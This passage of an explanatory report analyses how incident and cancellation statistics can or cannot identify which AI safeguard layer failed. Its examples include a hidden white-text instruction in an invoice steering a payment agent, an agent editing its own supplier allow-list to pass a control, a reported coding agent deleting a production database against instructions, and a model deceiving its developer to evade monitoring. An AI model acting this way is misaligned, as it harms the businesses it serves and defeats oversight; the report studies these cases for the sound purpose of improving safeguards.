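# Inferring which AI safeguard failed from incident and cancellation data

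## Safeguard layers, incidents and cancellations

Organisations that deploy AI systems rarely rely on a single safeguard. They test a system before release, restrict what it can do while it runs, and give people the means to stop it. Each of these successive protections is a safeguard layer, and engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea when they describe their approach to safety, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

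A regulator who learns that incidents have doubled in a year, or a manager who learns that the company has dropped a third of its AI projects, has to decide which safeguard layer to repair, and may have the money for only one or two repairs. Most of the figures available to them are totals. For example, the technology company IBM found that 97 per cent of organisations reporting a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls, and the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Whether such a total can show which layer to repair depends partly on the meanings of "incident", "cancellation" and "deficient", which people use loosely.

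### One payment through three layers

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps using software tools. This one reads incoming mail, looks up the supplier and prepares a bank payment. In the release review before launch, a team ran the agent on several hundred sample invoices, some of them forged, and decided to deploy it. Runtime controls in the payment software block payments above €10,000 and payments to accounts that are not on an approved supplier list. For human oversight, a clerk reads through the day's payments before the four o'clock bank run and can cancel any of them.

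A fraudster emails in the name of a long-standing supplier, giving a new bank account and asking for €8,000 on an open invoice. The agent treats the message as genuine. The review team had tested the agent on forged invoices but on hardly any forged changes of account, so nobody had noticed this weakness before the agent went live. The approved list should block the payment because the new account is not on it, but months earlier an administrator gave the agent permission to edit the list, to save the staff some typing. The agent updates the supplier's record and the payment passes that check. The clerk has 300 payments to read that afternoon, sees a familiar name beside an ordinary amount, and lets it through.

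Release review covers the whole system, while the software limits and the clerk check each payment. A weakness that reviewers miss therefore remains for every later task until someone reviews the system again. Reviewers are bound to miss some weaknesses in agents. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that checking the software also checks its behaviour in ordinary automation, but not in agents, because their behaviour depends on inputs that no test suite can list.

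An organisation also cannot move every rule into the runtime controls. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a test for where a requirement belongs. A rule suits automatic enforcement if the software can observe the event in time, the rule is precise enough to apply mechanically, and intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. A €10,000 limit passes easily, but whether a request looks right for a particular supplier depends too much on context, so the clerk has to judge it.

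### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of such an accident comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), in which the psychologist James Reason likened the defences of a hazardous technology to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; others rely on people, such as pilots and control room operators; and others are procedures. The wholesaler has one defence of each kind. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, but harm follows when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

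Reason traced the holes to two origins. Active failures are the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, like the clerk's quick glance at a familiar name. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers and managers, such as the administrator's decision to grant editing rights or the staffing that left one clerk with 300 payments. These conditions can exist for years without causing an incident. Reason considered them the better target for repair because an organisation can find and fix them before anything happens.

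*AI Safety* (2026) attributes many incidents with AI agents to interacting failures at several layers, with permissions and oversight among the weak points. Telukunta and colleagues classed 82 per cent of documented failures of agents in production as involving more than one layer. Their layers are scales of organisation, from the single agent to the whole fleet, so the figure does not count failed safeguards.

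Reason's Swiss cheese model gives no way to measure the holes. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), who wanted to apply it to aviation accidents, complained in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that the theory never defines what the holes are in everyday operations. They drew up their own list of failure types, starting from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. Reason later conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and added that it was never meant to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) quote this concession in *Good and bad reasons* but still defend the drawing as a shared image that lets people from different professions talk to each other.

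That defence has some merit, although people discussing the model may understand it differently. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who described themselves as familiar with the model. About 64 per cent took a hole to be a weakness in the defences, but only 31 per cent recognised that an active error is one of the holes. To make the system safer, 89 per cent would plug a hole and 32 per cent would add a slice.

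Plugging a hole is sensible advice for someone who knows which hole matters. To show that, the Swiss cheese drawing would need numbers, above all each layer's miss probability, which is the chance that the layer fails to stop a dangerous event that has reached it. Without these numbers, the drawing shows the same slice for a clerk who overlooks one fraudulent payment in a hundred and a clerk who overlooks sixty.

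### Incidents, near misses and the two rates

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, such as the wholesaler's loss of €8,000. If the clerk had struck out the payment, the same errors would have been a near miss, which is a dangerous event that a safeguard layer stopped before it caused harm.

Official definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other definitions and finds that some require actual harm and others do not. The European Union's AI Act requires it for a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts events of "near harm", and California's SB 53 makes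 some events reportable before anyone is hurt, such as when an advanced model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A payment that the clerk caught could therefore be counted as an incident in one total, as a hazard in another, and not at all in a third. In practice, the filters of the OECD's news-based monitor also let in stories about general patterns and accounts of possible vulnerabilities, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

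Excluding near misses makes it harder to judge a safeguard layer, because a near miss is evidence that a layer worked. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to aviation, where international rules require near misses to be investigated without blame, and to banking, where they are used to manage operational risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

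Incident totals also depend on how repeated failures are counted. If the agent pays forty forged invoices over a weekend because of the same flaw, that could count as one incident or forty. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counts a single harmful event or a continuous episode as one incident, and includes later lawsuits and fines in it. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem, so the counting rule may partly explain why a reported total doubles.

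An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the volume of use, meaning the number of tasks, decisions or miles in which an incident could have occurred. For example, 18 incidents in 120,000 payments is a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 payments.

A cancellation rate is the share of AI projects started that their owners abandoned, before or after deployment, so its denominator is projects rather than uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) retells a case that would count, Amazon's tool for rating job applicants. The tool had learned from past hiring to mark down women's résumés, and Amazon gave the project up after removing gendered terms did not fix the problem. Unlike an incident, which is a harm, a cancellation is a decision that people can make for many reasons.

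### Three meanings of "the deficient layer"

"The deficient layer" can mean three things, and each can identify a different layer. An auditor may mean the layer that performs below the specification its owner set. Someone with a budget to spend is more likely to mean the layer whose repair would prevent the most harm. Someone investigating a single accident means the layer that would have stopped that accident had it worked better.

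Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 fraudulent payment requests in a year, and someone has traced them all. For release review, a "miss" is a request that deceives the version of the agent that the reviewers released.

| Layer | Requests reaching it | Misses allowed by specification | Actual misses | Requests let through | Misses after a feasible repair | Incidents in the year after that repair alone |
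|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release review | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 10% | 9 |
| Runtime controls | 200 | 10% | 15% | 30 | 10% | 12 |
| Human oversight | 30 | 60% | 60% | 18 | 20% | 6 |

Only the runtime controls fall short of their specification, so an auditor would name them as the safeguard that failed. Bringing them up to standard would reduce the year's incidents from 18 to 12, while requiring the clerk to telephone every supplier whose bank details have changed would reduce them to 6. Human oversight is therefore the best safeguard to improve, even though the clerk was already catching exactly as much as the company's low standard required.

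In one of the 18 accidents, a dishonest supplier hid an instruction in a €900 invoice, using white text on a white page, and the agent paid €9,000 into the supplier's usual account. The account was on the approved list and the amount was under the limit, so runtime controls would have allowed the payment even if they were working perfectly. The clerk saw only the agent's summary, which gave the amount as €9,000, and the bank details had not changed, so the clerk had no reason to telephone. A test with hidden text before release would have exposed the weakness. This accident should therefore be attributed to release review, although that layer met its specification over the year.

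The ranking of repairs assumes that every incident costs the same and that changing one layer doesn't affect the others' miss probabilities. But a stricter release review might stop the crude frauds and leave the clerk with only the clever ones, which are easier to miss. Some incidents also can't be attributed to a single layer. Better reviewers, a locked supplier list or a more suspicious clerk would each have stopped the €8,000 payment, so an investigator who must name one layer needs a rule for choosing among them.

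Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) similarly argue in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* that analysts should locate the source of a behaviour before choosing an intervention. They divide the agent differently, into what the model has learned and the roles, goals and rules around it. But their warning that output rules can make an agent look compliant without correcting the underlying distortion also applies here.

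### One accident and a year's accidents

In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 487 records of agent-related events. An investigator with the logs could ask what permissions the agent held and who was monitoring it, and might well explain that loss correctly, but the explanation would not show why such losses had become more or less common.

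The wholesaler's files have the same limitation. All 18 incidents got past the clerk, because a payment that the clerk stops never becomes an incident. If fraudsters send 2,000 requests next year instead of 1,000, in the same mix, and no layer changes, incidents will double to 36. Someone reading the files one by one will find the same failures as before. Those failures help to explain each loss, but they don't explain why incidents doubled.

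Comparing harm in organisations that have a given safeguard with harm in those that don't can mislead because of confounding. This distortion arises when something else affects both whether a safeguard is present and how often harm occurs. For example, houses with burglar alarms may have more break-ins than houses without them, even if the alarms work well, because people with more to steal buy alarms and also attract burglars.

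The way records reach a collection can cause a related distortion. Kumar and colleagues examined the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records on fully autonomous systems and in 8 per cent of those on copilots that need a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute this gap to autonomy, because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Only two of the copilot records came from attacks in the field or spontaneous failures, against 33 for the fully autonomous systems. The other copilot records were researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures, which seldom involve real harm whatever the system (5 of 285 cases across the whole registry).

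## Why one incident rate cannot name the failed layer

Someone had traced all 1,000 of the wholesaler's fraudulent requests, so the year's 18 incidents could be calculated as 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.6. Most organisations know only the final number of incidents, and they can't work backwards from a single incident rate to the layer that failed.

### The multiplicative model

Let h be the rate of dangerous situations, meaning tasks that would end in harm if no layer stopped them. Let m1, m2 and m3 be the miss probabilities of release review, runtime controls and human oversight. Then:

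incident rate = h × m1 × m2 × m3

The formula holds whether or not the layers are independent, because each miss probability counts only the situations that reach its layer. Independence matters when someone measures each layer separately and multiplies the results. In an illustration by Dung and Mai, ten independent safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times. Without independence, the only guarantee is that the layers together miss no more often than the best one alone, according to *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails on generative AI.

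Safety engineers in the process industries call this multiplication "layer of protection analysis". Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies it to a petrol tank that overflows while a ship is unloading, the kind of accident that caused the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. Staff open the valves to the wrong tank about once in 200 deliveries, which at 50 deliveries a year creates one dangerous situation every four years. An alarm, a second operator's check and an automatic cut-off each miss one case in ten. An explosion also needs still air (a 3 per cent chance) and delayed ignition (80 per cent). Multiplying these figures gives about six explosions per million years from this one mistake. The inputs come from estimates of human error, equipment failure rates and weather records, and could not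 have been learned by counting explosions.

A layer can also have different miss probabilities for different dangers. If the tank's level gauge sticks, the alarm fails too because it relies on the same gauge, so Chambers raises the alarm's miss probability from 0.1 to 1 for that case. AI filters can have the same weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a chatbot protected by its own training, a filter on user input and a filter on its answers, using made-up but plausible detection rates. A malicious instruction that a user types gets past all three 6 per cent of the time. The input filter doesn't check documents that the chatbot retrieves, so an instruction in one of those gets through 42 per cent of the time.

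On those figures, if nine in ten attacks are typed in, 9.6 per cent of all attacks succeed. If attackers switch to an even split between the two methods, 24 per cent succeed. There are then two and a half times as many incidents, although neither the number of attacks nor the safeguards have changed.

### Four explanations for one doubling

Suppose a payments company runs an agent like the wholesaler's on millions of tasks, with the same kinds of safeguard. In the first year it faces 1,000 dangerous situations per million tasks. The miss probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so 200 situations get past release review, 20 of those also get past the runtime controls, and 10 become incidents. In the second year the incident rate rises to 20 per million tasks. At least four simple explanations could account for the increase.

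| What happened | h | m1 | m2 | m3 | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Release review misses twice as much | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Runtime controls miss twice as much | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Human oversight stops nothing | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Dangerous situations double | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 |

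A rise in the incident rate could have several causes, which call for different responses. The company might have rushed the review of a new model, loosened a permission, or given its clerks so much to read that they approve everything. Or fraudsters may have become more active while every layer works as well as before.

Changes in several layers at once could also produce a rate of 20. All three layers could have become about 26 per cent leakier, or the reviewers could have halved their misses while the runtime controls let through four times as much. In the second case, the rate would have been 40 without the reviewers' improvement.

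The rate can rule out some explanations. Had it tripled to 30, worse human oversight could not have been the whole explanation, because the clerks would have had to miss 150 per cent of what reached them. But that argument depends on knowing the first year's miss probabilities. Someone who knows only that the rate is 20 can conclude little more than that at least 20 dangerous situations occurred per million tasks.

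A manager may still be able to choose a repair without knowing which layer failed. In the formula, halving any layer's miss probability halves the incident rate. If a trial has shown that telephoning suppliers cuts the clerks' misses by two thirds, the company can expect two thirds fewer incidents, whether the clerks now miss 30 per cent of bad payments or 90 per cent, provided that the trial's result carries over and the other layers stay as they are. This doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which layer has fallen below its specification.

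### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. A quantity is not identifiable if two different values could produce exactly the same data. The table shows such values for all four terms. For example, h could be 1,000 or 2,000, and m1 could be 0.2 or 0.4, with 20 incidents per million in every case.

More data of the same kind makes the estimated rate more precise, but it doesn't help identify the failed layer, because all four explanations predict the same rate of 20 incidents per million tasks. After a million tasks, the company has seen about 20 incidents, and chance could easily have made it 16 or 24. After a billion tasks, it has seen about 20,000, and chance moves the estimated rate by only about 0.14 per million either way. Splitting the year into months doesn't help either, because each month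 adds one known rate but four unknown terms, unless the company can assume that some of those terms stay constant.

Network engineers have the same difficulty finding out where the internet is losing data. They can send test packets from one end of a route and count how many arrive at the other. In *A Network Coding Approach to Loss Tomography*, Sattari, Markopoulou and colleagues (2010) consider two links in a row with no measuring point between them. A missing packet could have disappeared on either link, so the count determines only the product of the two links' success rates. Engineers usually treat such links as a single link.

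The payments company could do the same if it knew that h had stayed at 1,000. It could then correctly report that its safeguards as a whole now miss 2 per cent of dangerous situations instead of 1 per cent. But while network engineers know how many packets they sent, a company seldom knows how many dangerous situations its agents met, so it may not be able to report even this overall rate.

### Competing risks

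Besides a total, some records include when and how each system first failed. Medical statisticians have long worked with similar records. A person who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer, so researchers see only when the person died and from which cause. They call the causes competing risks, and want to know how long people would live if medicine eliminated one of them.

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that such records can't be used to determine this without an assumption about how the causes are related. David Cox had reached the result earlier, and *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) credits it to both.

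The proof starts from any set of ages and causes of death in a group of animals, however closely the causes are connected. For each age, it calculates the rate of death from each cause among the animals still alive. If the causes were independent and had those same rates, they would produce the same ages and causes of death, so no amount of such data can show whether the causes are independent. Tsiatis therefore warned that the good fit of an independent model doesn't confirm independence, because such a model can always be made to fit.

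Wrongly assuming independence can lead to large errors. In one version of an example by Tsiatis, two causes of death are connected, and 37 per cent of animals would reach age 10 if only the first cause existed. The standard calculation, which assumes the causes are independent, gives 14 per cent.

The theorem concerns time, but safeguards present a close parallel, with the order of the layers in place of time. Each dangerous situation ends at the first layer that stops it, and nobody sees whether a later layer would have stopped it too. Suppose the payments company had a complete log in its first year, and that of every 1,000 dangerous situations, the agent that passed release review handled 800 safely, the runtime controls blocked 180, the clerks caught 10, and the other 10 became incidents.

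We cannot tell from the log how many incidents there would be if the company switched off the runtime controls. The clerks would then also face the 180 payments that the software used to block, and they have no track record with payments of that kind. There would still be only 10 incidents if they caught all of these payments, 100 if they were as likely to miss them as the ones they already see, and 190 if they missed them all.

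Statisticians can put similar limits on competing risks. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* discusses such limits for a machine that can break down in two ways. In practice, the limits often don't help much. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes them as "wide and uninformative" unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

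The theorem assumes that the record gives the type of each first failure, and it limits only what can be learned about a world with one cause removed. Such a record can still be used to measure what actually happened. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) explains that competing-risks data identify the rate of failure from each cause among those still at risk. For safeguards, the corresponding quantities are m1, m2 and m3, the share that each layer misses of what reaches it. So a company with the full log, rather than only an incident total, could see which layer had become worse, even if it couldn't predict the effect of removing one.

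### Masked causes of failure

Reliability engineers have studied a problem closer to the incident total. When a computer breaks down, a technician may replace a whole circuit board without finding out which part on it failed. Engineers call the cause of such a failure masked. *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo, 2017) analyses 172 hard drives observed over four years, and nobody had identified the cause of failure for 38 per cent of them.

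Most of this research concerns systems that stop working as soon as any one part fails, so the system's failure rate is the sum of its parts' rates. Towell (2026), in *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, gives an example of six devices with three parts each. Four devices failed in a combined running time of 18.7 units, an overall rate of about 0.21. Diagnosis identified a single part, part 2, as the cause of only one failure and narrowed the cause to two parts in the other three. The best estimates of the failure rates are 0.137 for part 2 and 0.0385 for each of the other parts.

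Masking affects only how the total of 0.21 is divided among the parts. In Towell's analysis, if two parts always appear together on the list of possible causes, any division of their joint rate fits the data equally well.

Knowing the cause of even a few failures can greatly improve estimates of each part's failure rate. *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data* (Lin, Usher and Guess, 1993) uses 30 simulated failures of a system whose three parts each had a true failure rate of 1. The cause was known in 20 cases and partly or wholly masked in the other 10, and the estimated rates were 0.86, 0.99 and 1.11. When no failure has a known cause, however, the paper's equations can give some parts a rate of zero or less, which is impossible for parts that do fail.

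Towell sets out several assumptions that these methods rely on. Parts must fail independently of each other. The list of suspects must always include the part that failed, and any given list must be equally likely whichever part on it failed. The way technicians diagnose failures must not depend on the failure rates the analyst is trying to estimate. Incident investigators could easily violate the equal-likelihood assumption, for instance by suspecting a clerk more readily than a review team.

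More basically, one broken part is enough to stop the computer, whereas an incident has to get past every layer. Rodrigues and colleagues also cover systems that fail only when the last part fails, which are a somewhat better match for safeguards. For safeguards, the overall rate depends on a product of miss probabilities instead of a sum of failure rates, but it still determines only that product, not the individual probabilities.

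Engineers' usual remedy for masking works less well here. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* proposes examining a sample of failures intensively and using the findings to estimate how often each part is defective. This works because the laboratory has a defective part to find. In the payments company's second year, even a perfect investigation of every incident would find three misses each time, whichever row of the table was true.

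Investigators might notice that someone had loosened a permission. To judge how much that mattered, they would also need to know how many dangerous payments the software still blocked, which the incident data does not include.

### What restores identification

The company could distinguish between the four explanations if it had any of the following:

- Counts at each layer. If the company records how many dangerous situations reach a layer and how many get through, it can calculate the miss probability by division.
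- Deployments that differ in which layers they have. The incident rate with a layer, divided by the rate without it, gives that layer's miss probability.
- A known change to one layer while everything else stays the same. Comparing the rates before and after shows the factor by which that layer's misses changed. It doesn't show their level, since a halving could be from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.8 to 0.4.
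- Outside knowledge of all the other terms. If the company knows h, m1 and m2, the incident rate gives it m3.

Differing deployments help identify the failed layer. Suppose that in its second year the company runs four versions of its service, one with all three layers and three that each lack a different layer. The four explanations now predict different incident rates per million tasks.

| What happened | All three layers | Without release review | Without runtime controls | Without human oversight |
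|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release review misses twice as much | 20 | 50 | 200 | 40 |
| Runtime controls miss twice as much | 20 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Human oversight stops nothing | 20 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Dangerous situations double | 20 | 100 | 200 | 40 |

No two rows are the same. If the version without release review has 50 incidents per million, then m1 is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, and the reviewers are missing twice as much as they used to. The company can calculate the other two miss probabilities the same way, and once it has all three, it can calculate h.

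Few companies would run a payment service without runtime controls as an experiment, but comparing even two versions can be useful. Suppose the company has only the complete service and a version without the clerks who provide human oversight. If both have 20 incidents per million, the clerks are stopping nothing. If the version without clerks has 40, the clerks are doing as well as before, and the company can't tell whether the problem comes from release review, runtime controls or a rise in fraud. Sattari and colleagues describe the same limit in networks, where the effects of two links can't be separated if every route includes both. To separate two layers, the company needs a deployment with only one of them.

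The comparison also requires that the versions face the same dangers, and that the remaining layers handle the additional situations that reach them as well as they handle the others. Neither is certain. A company may well remove the clerk from the tasks it considers safest, which would make human oversight look less effective than it is.

Research on competing risks relies on a similar assumption. Heckman and Honoré showed that, under certain conditions, measured differences between individuals can overcome the result of Cox and Tsiatis. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses characteristics that affect one risk but not the other. According to the paper, researchers can't directly observe whether this holds, but the full set of assumptions leads to a test that the data can fail.

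Outside knowledge is the easiest of the four to misuse, because any error in the assumed values carries over into the one the company calculates. Suppose the company assumes last year's values for h, m1 and m2 and observes 20 incidents per million. It calculates that m3 is 1.0 and concludes that the clerks have stopped catching anything. But if the runtime controls now miss 20 per cent instead of 10, the clerks are working as well as before and the company has blamed the wrong layer. Chambers cautions against reusing the figures from the petrol tank example elsewhere and tells operators to justify their own case by case.

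An analyst can also supply the missing knowledge as prior beliefs, giving a range of plausible values for each term. Towell lists this among the remedies for parts that the data can't separate. The software will then produce an estimate for every layer, but the analyst's beliefs determine how it divides responsibility for the incidents among the layers, however many incidents the company adds to the total.

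## What a cancelled project says about its safeguards

An incident rate alone can't identify which layer of safeguards failed, so an investigator needs a second figure. The cancellation rate is the one most often in the news, and it looks promising because release review is the only layer that can stop a whole project. If reviewers have become careless, companies might cancel fewer projects and suffer more incidents.

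### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2025) attributed the cancellations in its 40 per cent forecast to "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". Only the third reason concerns safeguards, and the wording does not specify what share of the cancellations it would explain. The forecast would come true whether companies dropped all of those projects over cost or all of them over risk controls. Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma described most of the projects as early experiments driven by hype, which suggests that Gartner expected business reasons to dominate.

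The press release includes one poll, which doesn't cover cancellation. In January 2025 Gartner asked 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investment in agentic AI. Of these, 19 per cent reported significant investments, 42 per cent conservative ones and 8 per cent none, while 31 per cent were waiting or unsure. The release doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 40 per cent, what it counts as a cancellation, or which projects make up the total. Gartner also estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real, and that the rest have relabelled chatbots and other older products. It is unclear whether the 40 per cent includes projects built on these relabelled products.

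Gartner had given a similar list of causes before, when it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. The trade site APMdigest gives those causes as poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs "or" unclear business value. Ward (2026), in *Why do AI initiatives fail*, turns the newer forecast of cancellations into a claim that more than 40 per cent of agentic projects "will fail", but a company that drops an agent because it costs more than it saves may have made a good decision. According to the Japanese trade site DIGITAL X (2026), an analyst at Gartner Japan was still giving the 40 per cent figure and the same three reasons in August 2026.

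### Surveys of abandoned projects

The best documented measurement comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which includes the question's wording. S&P asked respondents, "to the best of your knowledge", what percentage of their organisation's proof-of-concept AI projects (small trials of whether an idea works) were abandoned before production. The average answer was 46 per cent. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17 per cent to 42 per cent in a year. The whole survey had 1,006 respondents.

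The average is taken across companies, so a company that dropped one of its two trials counts as much as one that dropped 100 of 200. *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) dated the 42 per cent to "so far this year", but S&P had finished its survey in November 2024. The figure covers AI projects of all kinds and predates Gartner's forecast about agents, so it can't confirm that forecast.

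S&P's published results don't break abandoned projects down by reason. The closest they come is reporting that a fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project's cancellation or failure. S&P also asked what made generative AI hard to adopt, and the most common answers were data privacy, security and cost. These are obstacles to adoption, but a reader could easily take them for reasons for abandonment because CIO Dive reported them directly after the abandonment figures. The trend doesn't support that explanation, at least for security. S&P Global (2025) reports that the share of organisations naming security risks as a challenge fell by 7 percentage points in the same year that the share abandoning most of their projects more than doubled.

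The following year's survey used a different measure. Across all industries, S&P Global (2026) found that organisations had terminated an average of 26 per cent of their AI initiatives. In energy and utilities the figure was 34 per cent, including 9 per cent decommissioned after deployment. The 26 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 46 per cent, which concerns trials that never reached production, because the new measure also covers initiatives that are still running or undecided. In energy, 37 per cent of the past year's initiatives were operating successfully, which leaves 29 per cent neither successful nor terminated. Hanselman and Johnston (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases*, report that many projects are stuck in limited deployment. Companies will presumably cancel some of these later, so the cancellation rate for such young projects is provisional.

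Other surveys from 2026 combine cancellation with milder disappointments:

- Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, reports that 78 per cent of organisations had seen projects "fail or stall". That is the sum of the 35 per cent reporting failures and the 43 per cent whose projects were still in pilot.
- Page (2026), in *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready*, gives a figure of more than 86 per cent for companies with delays or cancellations due to data concerns. The survey came from Iron Mountain, a company that sells information management.
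- In a survey of 600 chief information officers covered by ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks*, 85 per cent said that being unable to explain AI outcomes had delayed or stopped projects. This reason is closer to a safeguard than most, but a delay may end in a safer release.

Even surveys that ask about abandonment give very different figures. *AI Rollback* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that 18 per cent of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI projects after quality failures and adoption problems. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half had abandoned projects over unclear goals. Both figures count any firm that dropped at least one project, so they depend heavily on how many projects each firm has. If every project had a 10 per cent chance of being dropped, independently of the others,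 19 per cent of firms with two projects would have dropped at least one, as would 52 per cent of firms with seven.

When respondents give reasons, they rarely mention safeguards. *Why are your AI projects failing?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey by the company Latch of people whose AI projects had fallen short. For 27 per cent, the main reason was missing or inaccurate information, and 17 per cent said the system didn't understand how the work was done. Another 13 per cent blamed poor connections to existing systems, and 8 per cent blamed the technology's abilities. But a project can fall short without being cancelled, and a manager who never tested the safeguards is unlikely to blame them.

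### The Standish precedent

Software engineers have long argued about figures like these. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, predicted in *The CHAOS Report* that organisations would cancel 31 per cent of software projects. People quoted the figure for years as proof of a software crisis.

Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, pointed out that by its own account Standish had asked executives to share "failure stories", which is a poor way to find out how common failure is. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to Standish's definition of success, which depended on how close a project came to its original estimates. A company could improve its score by padding its estimates. Standish kept its data private, so outsiders couldn't check the figures. Its chairman replied that readers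 should regard the figures as the firm's opinion.

*A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (El Emam and Koru, 2008), which has a published method, found lower cancellation rates. Organisations had cancelled about 16 per cent of projects in 2005 and 12 per cent in 2007 before delivering anything. Standish's own figure had fallen to 19 per cent by 2006, so the two sides were closer on cancellations than their dispute suggests. Standish's 1994 figure of 31 per cent may have been partly right for its time, though nobody can tell how much of the decline was real. Gartner's 40 per cent has weaker support than Standish's 31 because it is a forecast and comes without even a disputed sample of projects.

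### Why a cancellation is ambiguous

Even an accurate cancellation rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose the payments company drops three agents in one year. Reviewers find that the first obeys instructions hidden in invoices. The second edits the approved supplier list during a trial, and the software fails to block the change. The third works well but costs more than the clerks it was meant to replace.

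A project may be cancelled because release review caught a problem, because its runtime controls failed, or for reasons unrelated to safeguards. A count of cancellations treats all three cases the same. Even the stated reason "inadequate risk controls" is ambiguous, because it can mean that reviewers stopped the project after finding its runtime controls too weak. In that case, the review worked and the runtime controls were deficient.

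A high cancellation rate can also be a sign of good management. *Businesses still battle to scale AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents in which "high performers" had positive returns on 81 per cent of their AI initiatives. Gartner defined high performers partly as those that regularly review projects and reallocate or discontinue the weak ones. This practice may also have inflated the 81 per cent figure, if respondents left out projects they had already dropped.

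For cancellations before deployment, a short formula shows how business and safety reasons combine. Let b be the share of projects that a company drops for business reasons, and s the share of the remaining projects that release review stops. The cancellation rate c is then:

c = b + (1 − b)s

If a company drops 30 per cent of its projects for business reasons and review stops 10 per cent of the rest, it cancels 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 37 per cent. If it drops 25 per cent for business reasons and review stops 16 per cent of the rest, it cancels 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.16, which is also 37 per cent, even though review is 60 per cent more likely to stop a project that reaches it. With a cancellation rate of 37 per cent, review could be stopping anywhere from none to 37 per cent of the projects that aren't dropped for business reasons. The company therefore can't work out how often review stops projects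 from the cancellation rate alone, however many projects it counts.

A company that recorded its reasons could calculate s, but it still wouldn't know how good its reviewers were. Suppose they stop 10 per cent of the projects that reach them. That could mean that 20 per cent of the projects are dangerous and the reviewers catch half of those, or that 10 per cent are dangerous and they catch them all. It could also mean that 10 per cent are dangerous and the reviewers catch 55 per cent of those, while wrongly stopping 5 per cent of the safe projects. s also omits dangerous projects that the reviewers catch, send back for repair and later release.

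The number of cancellations also depends on when a company checks for risk. In the S&P survey, companies with below-average abandonment were more than 10 percentage points more likely to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects. They may simply choose better projects. But a company that rejects ten risky ideas before starting them has no cancellations to report. If it started the same ten and stopped them in review, it would report ten cancellations, even though the public would be equally protected.

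### Cancellations and incidents together

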